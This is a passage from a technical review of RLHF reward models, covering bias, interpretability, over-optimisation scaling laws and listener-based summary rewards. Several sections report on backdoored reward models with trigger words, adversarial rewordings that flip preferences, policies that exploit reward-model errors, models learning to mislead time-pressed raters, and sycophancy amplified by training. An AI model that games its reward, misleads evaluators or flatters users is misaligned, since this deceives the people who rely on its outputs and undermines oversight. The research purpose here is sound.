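However, the swapping test doesn't detect the effect of a wrong prompt that lowers both responses' scores by the same amount, because the gap between them stays the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked at the scores' levels instead. They averaged the scores of each prompt's four responses and compared these averages with the average human ratings. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 across reward models, and it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. Such an instruction is an unusual input, which may explain part of the fall, but scores that didn't depend on the prompt wouldn't have changed.

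The two results are compatible because the prompt can strongly affect whether a response scores well but have much less effect on which of two responses wins. Both responses in a typical comparison are attempts to answer the prompt, so the network can often predict the winner from other qualities.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a separate network, called a prompt decoder, to link a response to what its prompt asked for. On 300 pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the decoder's signal distinguished chosen from rejected responses at about chance level. This is some evidence against the listener interpretation, because if a reader can infer the writer's intention equally well from both responses, that intention can't explain why one was chosen. However, the decoder is only a rough stand-in for a reader, and it may miss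 differences in how well a response does what the prompt asked.

### Looking inside the network

Scores can't show which properties of a text produced them, so other researchers examine the vectors inside the network. A single number in such a vector rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector $h$ as a much longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero for any given text:

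$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W' z + b'$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ and penalises active features, in the hope that each feature will represent one property, such as an apology or a line of code.

*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to study what a reward model has learned about safety. It selects features that are much more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones, or the reverse, and has GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety. It keeps only the features with the top rating, then tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the training data. This test is more informative than the rating, because GPT-4o could easily label a feature "safety" when it responds only to stock refusal phrases. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward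 model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. If those features really correspond to properties such as coverage and length, a developer could check directly which property made answer A score higher than answer B.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make the score fragile, using three methods. In the first, the researchers find the words in two answers that the score is most sensitive to. GPT-4o replaces those words without changing the meaning, and they repeat this until the reward model prefers the worse answer. In the second, they add a sentence to the better answer warning that it may be harmful, and a sentence to the worse answer assuring the reader that it is safe. In the third, they use reward models with a backdoor, planted through the training data, that makes a trigger word reverse the preference.

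These manipulated pairs activate a distinctive set of features. A small classifier can use those features to tell manipulated pairs from ordinary ones, but it does much worse with the raw vectors. Suppressing the features when the model scores an answer prevents many of the wrong preferences without retraining. So at least some reversals depend on a limited set of features that a developer can find and suppress.

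It is unclear how much this reveals about ordinary scores, because the paraphrasing method searches for failures and stops when it finds one. It shows that harmful rewordings exist, not how common they are. Some rewordings also change the tone. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the original answer gently suggests trying deep breaths when stressed. The paraphrase opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding", which many people would find flippant. A warning that an answer may be misleading might also make a reader trust it less, so a reward model that lowers the score is responding roughly as a person would. The features may partly detect GPT-4o's phrasing and the added sentences.

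### Length and style

The 2020 summarisation model preferred longer summaries more than its raters did, and current reward models still have a similar problem. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 comparisons in the usual way. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between an answer's length and the score the model gave it was 0.53. This correlation has no obvious source in the training data, where the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). The preference may come partly from the base model, or from particular kinds of comparison in which long answers won.

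To reduce the correlation between length and score, the researchers added a small classifier that guesses from the reward model's internal vectors which of two answers is longer, and they penalised the reward model for making this easy. The correlation fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, which was still the lowest of the methods they compared. The share of variance in scores explained by length fell from 28% to 22%. Some of the remaining correlation is probably legitimate, since a fuller answer is often a better one. Because a correlation can't separate this legitimate effect from bias, 0.53 doesn't measure the size of the bias.

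In their experiments on format and flattery, Li and colleagues planted the bias themselves. They mixed about 70,000 ordinary comparisons with a few in which a response in bold type beat the identical response in plain type, or a list beat the same content without list formatting. The bold-type pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. The resulting model preferred bold type 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Without the planted pairs, it preferred bold type 49% of the time, which is essentially no preference. About 500 misleading examples among 70,000 were therefore enough to create a strong preference for bold type, presumably because nothing else in those pairs could explain why one response won.

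To test flattery, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." at the start of many training responses. The model learned to favor or penalize the phrase depending on whether it appeared more often in chosen or rejected responses. When the phrase was in 80% of the data, and more often in the chosen response, the model picked the better of two ordinary responses 86.4% of the time. Adding the phrase to the worse response lowered accuracy to 79.7%. When the phrase had appeared mostly in rejected responses, adding it to the worse response raised accuracy from 82.3% to 90.7%.

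A reward model that favours lists because its raters did is an accurate model of those raters, so responding to a surface feature is not always an error. Problems arise when the model applies the preference more strongly or more widely than the raters would, and a policy in training can exploit the difference.

### Small differences in meaning

There is also good evidence that reward models respond to meaning. The 2020 model was sensitive to swapping the people in a summary, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a similar example from a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters and a training method that makes its score meaningful at every token. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the answer "Rome" gets the highest score. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowers the score at first, but the score partly recovers once the phrase turns out to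 be true. Adding "also known as The City of Love", a nickname for Paris, lowers it, and so does changing the answer to "Rome, GA", which is a town in Georgia.

The two nicknames are nearly the same length and have the same form, so length and style can't explain the difference. Familiarity might, because "Rome" and "Eternal City" often appear together in ordinary text. The evidence also comes from a single question, which the researchers chose as an illustration. Still, the score fell for false additions and partly recovered for a true one, and a network that responded only to surface features would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

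*RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to testing whether reward models favor the response that fits the user's intention. It starts with several responses on one topic in different styles, then pairs each with a request written to make it the best choice. One response defines armed robbery in terse legal language and is paired with a request for a precise legal definition. Another explains the term casually and at length, and is paired with a request for a teenagers' safety workshop. Since both responses cover the same topic, which one is better depends only on the request.

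If the benchmark tests each pair of responses under both requests, a model that ignored the request would get exactly half right, since it would score the same response higher both times. Two recent 8-billion-parameter models from the developer Skywork got 70% and 68% right, and an older one got 65%. A model would get 70% right if it switched to the right response for 40% of the pairs and scored the same response higher both times for the other 60%. For the older model, the shares would be about 30% and 70%. Real models probably also switch the wrong way sometimes, which would make the share of correct switches somewhat higher.

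## Does the score keep its meaning when a model is trained to raise it?

Reward models appear most accurate on ordinary outputs, which nobody picked for their scores. But developers use the highest-scoring outputs, and a search for high scores finds both good outputs and outputs that the reward model overrates.

### Why selection favours errors

A reward model's score is true quality plus an error, $r = q + e$. Suppose the quality of a base model's summaries follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two invented reward models score them. The noisy model's errors are random and vary as much as quality does, so it ranks only 75% of random pairs correctly. The other model scores 99 summaries in 100 exactly right but rewards a flaw in the hundredth, giving it a score of 6 when its quality is −3. This model ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly.

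The table shows the average score and quality of the summary that each model picks by best-of-N selection.

| Candidates | Noisy model: score | Noisy model: quality | Rare-flaw model: score | Rare-flaw model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | −2.6 |

With the noisy model, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for errors of this kind, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. That share is never negative, so such random noise makes the score rise more than quality does but can't make quality fall.

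The rare-flaw model does make it fall. Among 256 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed summary always scores higher than the unflawed ones. The model's accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal this, because flawed summaries are too rare there to affect it much.

Reinforcement learning can go further because it can make outputs common that the base model almost never writes. Suppose the base model writes a flawed summary a million times less often than a sound one, but the flawed one scores 1 point higher. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the ideal policy writes the flawed summary about 485 times as often as the sound one.

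### The curve from 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows that a reward model's score can stop tracking human preferences when a policy is trained to raise it. The researchers trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using different KL penalties, and asked human raters to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the score became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences. Training or selecting for a higher score past the point where people's ratings begin to fall is called over-optimisation.

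The researchers pointed out that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. But the problem also occurs with scores that aren't learned. When they used best-of-N selection to raise ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

### Scaling laws

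Measuring these curves with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised the smaller models' scores and measured how the gold score changed.

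They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

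Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their curves peaked higher. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from training because they started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length.

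The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified setting, that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

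$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among outputs, and $p$ is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. The idea is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs. The best a policy can do is to pick the finest relevant one among them, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model brings no more guaranteed benefit. Doubling a large set of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 more KL divergence.

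To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learner, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains open. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. The proof also assumes that each output's quality is unrelated to that of any other, so a learner can't use comparisons to infer anything about outputs it hasn't seen. Real reward models do generalise to new outputs, which makes them useful but also leads to their errors.

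### Detecting and forecasting the fall

A developer without a gold model needs another warning sign. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for one inside the reward model. They make it compress each response into a small internal vector that keeps what helps to predict preferences and discards as much else as possible. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance between each new response's vector and those of the responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. This distance accounts for how much those earlier responses vary in each direction. A shift of 3 units counts as 3 in a direction where they have a standard deviation of 1, but as 30 where they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

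In tests with four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model lay far outside the normal range. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop. The researchers also subtracted this distance from the reward during training. With Llama 2, GPT-4 compared the resulting policy's answers with those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. It preferred the first policy's answers on 66% of helpfulness prompts and the second's on 10%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 43% and 16%, and the remaining comparisons in both sets were ties. The method also did better on the Reddit summarisation task.

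This is weaker evidence about human listeners because GPT-4 both identified the exploits and judged the results. GPT-4 was looking for known symptoms such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that miss the point. In ordinary reward models, outliers didn't reliably match the responses it identified, so outliers only work as a warning with the special training. Even then, an outlier is just an unusual response, so the warning might flag a summary much better than any the old policy wrote and miss a false claim written in a normal style.

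Choi and colleagues try to forecast human ratings before optimisation begins. Their formula, $A\sqrt{d} + Bd$, where $d$ is the KL divergence, needs a sample of texts that several people have rated. In one test on the SummEval news summaries, they treated one rater's scores as the target for optimisation and the other raters' scores as the truth. At a divergence of 0.10, the other raters' scores rose by 0.21 on average, and the forecast was off by 0.017. Without the $B$ term, it was off by 0.031. When an open reward model replaced the single rater, the $B$ term reduced the error by 27%.

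These forecasts cover only very gentle optimisation. Choosing the better of two outputs usually gives a divergence of about 0.19, already beyond the range that Choi and colleagues checked, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. A negative $B$ predicts that gains will flatten, not that they will reverse. When the researchers trained a small policy with DPO, its gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence, and a second reward model, not people, measured that gain. A developer can use the method to judge whether a first small step is worthwhile, but not to predict when gains will start to reverse.

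### A wrong listener or a misled one

For the listener interpretation, a falling curve is only one of two ways training can go wrong. Suppose a policy learns to end every summary of the post about the unpaid loan by asking the same question twice, because the reward model gives higher scores to summaries that close with questions. Readers find this silly and like the summaries less, so the reward model's predictions don't match the reactions of any real listener.

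Suppose the policy learns to add the false claim about the brother's holiday, and readers who believe it rate the summaries higher than before. The reward model predicted their ratings correctly, but the claim misled them.

| Result of training | Score | Approval by real people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Rises | Rises or holds |
| Wrong listener | Rises | Falls | Could go either way |
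| Misled listener | Rises | Rises | Falls |

Only the wrong-listener case is over-optimisation in the sense used above, because approval never falls when listeners are misled. A developer who tracks only approval would mistake the misled-listener case for a success.

The scaling laws don't cover errors in human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, since their gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, which makes its labels correct by definition. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In Nguyen's terms, the fault there lies in the real listener, the person judging, rather than in the reward model's approximation of that listener. Improving the approximation could make the problem worse, because it would guide the policy more accurately toward what people wrongly believe.

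### Raters who approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model misled people in two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task, and earned more when they judged correctly.

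The researchers trained the question-answering policies against either a reward model made for the task or a general one based on users' votes between chatbots. For the programming policy, they used a simple automatic test instead of a reward model, and designed the test to imitate how people check code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
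|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, automatic test | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The raters spent at least as much time on the later outputs, so they weren't getting careless. When the researchers trained policies on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which points to the reward as the cause.

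However, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. For the question task, the code left the passage out of the reward models' input, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. It also cut the policy's passage so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and it cut off about a third of the programming problems.

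The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer language model, the policy learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the score rose. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other two rewards. They accept that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead people.

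Given the critique, the original percentages are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. But the flawed experiment still shows what can happen when a reward model can't see the source, like someone who reads only the summary. Training against that reward model rewarded whatever sounded right, and the trained model also misled people who had the passage but little time to search it. Raters judging summaries of long documents could be in much the same position.

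### Flattery

Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, is a more familiar case in which the score correctly predicts the listener's judgment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses and trusted the model more. A reward model that scored the sycophantic responses higher would be predicting those ratings accurately.

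Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what optimisation does with such a preference. Suppose a share $p$ of the base model's answers agree with a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ among those answers and $m_0$ its average among answers that correct the user. Under the ideal policy, the share that agree becomes

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

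Suppose the base model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers always score 0.3 higher because 57% of raters prefer them. The trained policy then agrees 25% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, 83% with $\beta$ at 0.1, and 99% with $\beta$ at 0.05. The reward model represents the raters' slight preference accurately, but a low $\beta$ magnifies it in the policy.

Training can also make a model agree with users more often even when answers that agree score lower on average. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers that agree can be enough. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

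*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines how far human comparisons favour agreement, using three preference datasets and a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and many of the largest differences arose where agreeing was appropriate. So the data encourages agreement only in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and how the developer collected the judgements.

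The effects on users vary too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophantic help kept people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task, but notes that more agreement doesn't always bring more trust. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rates chatbots' answers for agreement and flattery, and finds no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. This is roughly what one would expect if raters favour agreement only in some contexts and developers now watch for it.

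### What the remedies can fix

The KL penalty works against a wrong listener, apparently just by limiting how far the policy moves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The penalty can also limit the effect of a misled listener, but not selectively. In the flattery example, raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1 would hold agreement with false beliefs at 25%, but it would also weaken every useful preference by the same factor of 20.

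Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's new outputs is a better way to correct a reward model that mispredicts what raters prefer. Once flawed summaries become common, raters see and reject them, and the next reward model learns to score them lower. From their formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,b\,d$. They assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, but didn't test this. If raters believe the invented detail about the holiday, however, they will keep choosing summaries that contain it, and each new reward model will learn the mistake again from more data.

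Ensembles have the same limit. A developer trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, so that an output must score well on all of them. If four models had independent errors as large as those of the noisy model above, averaging would raise the real share of a gain in score from 50% to 80%. If half of the error variance were common to all four, the share would be only 62%. Reward models trained on similar data do share errors. This is probably why Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it. Averaging cannot remove the raters' own errors, because every model in the ensemble shares them.

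Looking inside the network may not help much either when a model misleads its listeners. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs with nearly perfect accuracy, but it did little better than chance on the policies they had trained themselves.

Information that the raters lacked does help, such as the true answer, a check against the source or, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, the outcome. Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts just enough from the reward for agreeing answers to keep the policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the base model does. In the example above, it would subtract 0.3. The policy would still agree with 20% of false beliefs, as the base model did, and the developer would need to know which beliefs are false.

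## What would a fuller model of the listener add?

A writer can't tell from a score of 6 out of 10 whether a summary is too long or unfaithful, because a reward model covers only one row of the listener's table. Researchers have tried to recover the missing detail by having the reward model explain its scores in writing, or by testing what a separate reader learns from the text. Other researchers infer a person's goals from how they phrase their request.

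### Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two outputs, compares the outputs in writing, and names a winner. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains one by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for naming the right winner and −1 otherwise. The training includes no examples of good reasoning. The model's instructions include criteria such as accuracy and level of detail, and a warning against favouring an output for its length or position. To choose among more than two outputs, the researchers run a knockout tournament.

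They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to name the winner straight away. The table shows both models' accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench.

| Part of RewardBench | Winner named directly | Reasons written first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |

Writing out reasons helped a lot where careful checking can settle which answer is right, but lowered accuracy on difficult conversations. Judging a summary is partly like both tasks. Many of the training labels came from GPT-4o or automatic answer checks, so the verdicts only partly reflect human raters.

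*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels. The model judges each pair eight times, and the training label combines the balance of those verdicts with the model's labels from earlier rounds. A written critique gets a small bonus if its verdict matches the label and it closely resembles the other critiques. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 72.5 when trained on labelled data. But if all eight critiques of the loan summaries praised A for its detail and missed the false claim about the holiday, the method would reward the shared mistake, with no human reader to correct it.

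A rubric fixes the criteria in advance. Gehrmann points out that scoring several criteria separately can reduce the problems that come from optimising a single number. The developer still has to combine the results, usually as a weighted sum:

$$F = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$, between −1 and 1, is how far criterion $k$ favours the first output, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. Suppose coverage favours summary A by 0.8 and accuracy favours B by 0.6. If coverage has a weight of 0.6 and accuracy 0.4, A wins by 0.24. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B wins by 0.18. The writer can see from the separate values what to fix in each summary, which the single score couldn't show. But whoever wrote the rubric now sets the weights, whereas a reward model learns that balance from raters' choices.

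### Do the reasons decide the verdict?

Written reasons help a developer understand a verdict only if the verdict depends on them. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) show with a short calculation that rewarding correct verdicts doesn't ensure this. The average reward equals the probability of a correct verdict, so the reasons don't appear in it. A judge that picks the right response because it is longer, but cites its coverage, still gets full reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that in subjective evaluation, written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of producing it.

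Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this in judges of summaries. For most of their tests, a language model wrote two paraphrases with the same content, and the researchers attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. Five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the summaries with the labels swapped and then saw the correct labels. Although the texts stayed the same, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first hardly lowered that rate. It fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write notes with quotations before giving any verdict, then score the summaries from those notes alone.

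Labels might matter less for summaries that differ in quality, because a judge comparing two equally good texts has little else to go on. The study also has no confidence intervals. On another of its measures, the swapped labels barely moved the plain judges towards the summary the labels favoured, which is hard to reconcile with so many changed verdicts. A judge that ignores labels may still base its verdict on something it never mentions.

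A more direct test is to delete the reasons. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, using a model that predicts which of two images people prefer. When they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking", its accuracy went from 72% to 73%, so the reasoning had apparently contributed nothing.

Other models do depend on what they have written. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) finds that when a judge reasons first, its reasoning already contains a verdict, and the final verdict just copies it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests a fact-checking model that can fill in text in any order. When the model had to write a justification around a fixed, wrong verdict, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right answer in 44% of cases. In a second test, the model's verdict depended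 strongly on the quality of the justification it was given. Whether a verdict depends on the written reasoning therefore seems to vary with the model and its training, so a developer would have to run such a test on each new judge.

Developers can also reward good reasons directly. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward only if the verdict is right and a second model approves the reasoning. Sun and colleagues grade whether a judge's claims are sound, whether they cover the important issues, and whether they are enough to support the verdict. For the last of these, they assume the worst about anything the judge hasn't established. Suppose accuracy and coverage count equally, and a judge picks summary A after showing only that A leads on coverage by at least 0.5. Accuracy could still favour B by as much as 1, so the worst case is

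$$0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.25$$

and the reasons don't support the verdict. If the judge had also shown that the summaries were equally accurate, the worst case would be +0.25.

An 8-billion-parameter judge trained with these grades got 52.0% of JudgeBench right, counting a pair as right only if it judged the pair correctly in both orders. The same model trained on the same data only for correct verdicts got 48.3%. But other language models do the grading, and a well-supported reason isn't necessarily the one that produced the verdict.

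### A second reader for the reasons

Gambashidze and colleagues found a way to make the reasoning matter, using a second model that they call a listener. It is a frozen copy of the model they started from, which means its parameters don't change during training. The listener sees the images and the first model's reasoning, but not its final answer, and gives a probability $p$ that the correct image is the better one. The first model's reward is

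$$\text{format} + 0.5 \cdot \text{correct} + 0.5 \cdot \max(0,\ p - 0.5)$$

where "format" and "correct" are each 1 or 0. If the reasoning leaves the listener 90% sure of the right image, it earns a bonus of 0.2. The listener can't veto a verdict, because a correct answer earns its 0.5 whether or not the listener agrees.

With this bonus, accuracy on the same 5,139 image pairs was 76%. It fell to 70% when the researchers deleted the reasoning, so the verdicts now depended on it. But the share of answers that contradicted their own reasoning fell only from 10.1% to 8.3%, and accuracy on an older test set hardly changed, from 67.2% to 67.4%.

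The listener has direct access to the images, so it may reach the right answer without using the reasoning. It also has the same origins as the model it checks and probably shares some of its blind spots. More importantly for the listener interpretation, it responds to the judge's argument rather than to the output that people will read.

### Readers who see only the summary

For summaries, researchers have used a question-answering model as the listener. They give it only the summary, ask it questions whose answers are in the source, and check its answers. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, made questions by blanking out names and similar details in news articles. They compared the results with people's ratings of three systems' summaries of 100 articles. The probability that the model gave to the right answers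 had a correlation of 0.31 with ratings of relevance, which is low but higher than the 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

Training on the question-answering measure worked better than the correlation might suggest. Three people rated summaries of 50 articles on readability and relevance:

| Reward used in training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering | 6.96 | 6.21 |
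| The same, with extra training on the test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 |

The extra training in the last row didn't need reference summaries, because the questions came from the articles. Using ROUGE-L alone as the reward made the writing almost unreadable, while the mixed reward improved relevance and reduced readability only slightly.

The loan post shows what this kind of listener measures:

| Question | Post | Reader of A | Reader of B |
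|---|---|---|---|
| How much did she lend? | $2,000 | $2,000 | Can't tell |
| What does their mother want? | For her to let it go | For her to let it go | Can't tell |
| Has he paid her back? | No | Can't tell | No |
| Did he spend the loan on his holiday? | Doesn't say | Yes | Can't tell |

The answers show which facts B leaves out and which false belief A creates, while the preference scores of 1.1 and 0.3 don't. The share of questions answered correctly also has a natural zero, so a developer can use it to compare summaries of different posts, as long as the questions are about equally hard. Preference comparisons between summaries of the same post don't make this possible.

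However, Scialom and colleagues' method would never produce the last question, which is the crucial one. It makes questions from the post, so they cover only what the post contains, and A loses no points for its false claim. To catch that claim, a developer would also have to make questions from the summary and answer them from the post.

A summariser trained on such a reward can exploit it in other ways. *Less Is More* (2025) compares a frozen model's answers with known correct ones, giving full credit for an exact match and some for overlapping words. Rewarding a model's confidence is riskier. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to summarise a service's data about its users, and rewards it when the summary makes the correct prediction about a user more probable. During training, the summaries narrowed to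 users' past activity and dropped most of the information from other sources, because a few decisive facts raised the probability more than many subtle ones.

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, give the reader a better test. Their summariser reads a scientific paper in pieces and keeps a running summary of at most 500 tokens. A frozen model then answers five multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. It gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for replying that it has too little information, and −1/3 for a wrong answer, so random guessing earns nothing on average. During training, the summariser also gets a reward at every step for how much its summary helps to predict the right answer:

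$$\log q(\text{answer} \mid \text{summary}) - \log q(\text{answer} \mid \text{no summary})$$

where $q$ is a probability from another trained model. A summary that raises the answer's probability from 0.25 to 0.75 earns 1.1. Subtracting the second term keeps easy questions from inflating the reward.

Jeong and colleagues point out that a summariser could earn this reward by inventing plausible text that points to the right answer. They therefore add a second reward, which compares how probable the summary's words are with and without the material the summariser has just read. On 338 new papers, the reader scored 31.3% with a summariser that was only prompted, 54.4% with one trained only on the final test, and 66.4% with the full method, which dropped to 51.5% without the second reward.

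The second reward doesn't seem to have produced that last difference by preventing made-up claims. In the summaries of papers, only 0.6% of claims contradicted the sources without the second reward, compared with 1.1% with it. In a separate experiment on conversations, the second reward did reduce errors from 6.5% to 4.3%. It may help with papers for some other reason, such as preserving earlier details.

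This listener recovers content, like the one in Shen and colleagues' summariser. For a TL;DR, content is arguably more useful to measure than the writer's intention. But a list of correct facts could pass the test even if nobody would want to read it as a summary.

### Working out what a speaker wants

The listener interpretation takes the target intention as given, but people who ask for a summary want different things. Someone who writes "just tell me whether he paid her back" has revealed which fact they want, as well as a preference for short texts. In this exchange, the person is the speaker and the machine is the listener.

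Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, study this in a flight-booking game. A user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" has picked out one flight, which may also happen to be expensive. The wording suggests that the airline mattered and leaves open whether the user likes expensive flights. The model assumes that people choose a message $u$ partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe their preferences $\theta$:

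$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the message. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it identified the user's best flight in new sets of three 59.1% of the time. A version that used only the chosen flight did so 52.8% of the time, and one that used only the wording, 57.8%. So most of the useful information was in the wording.

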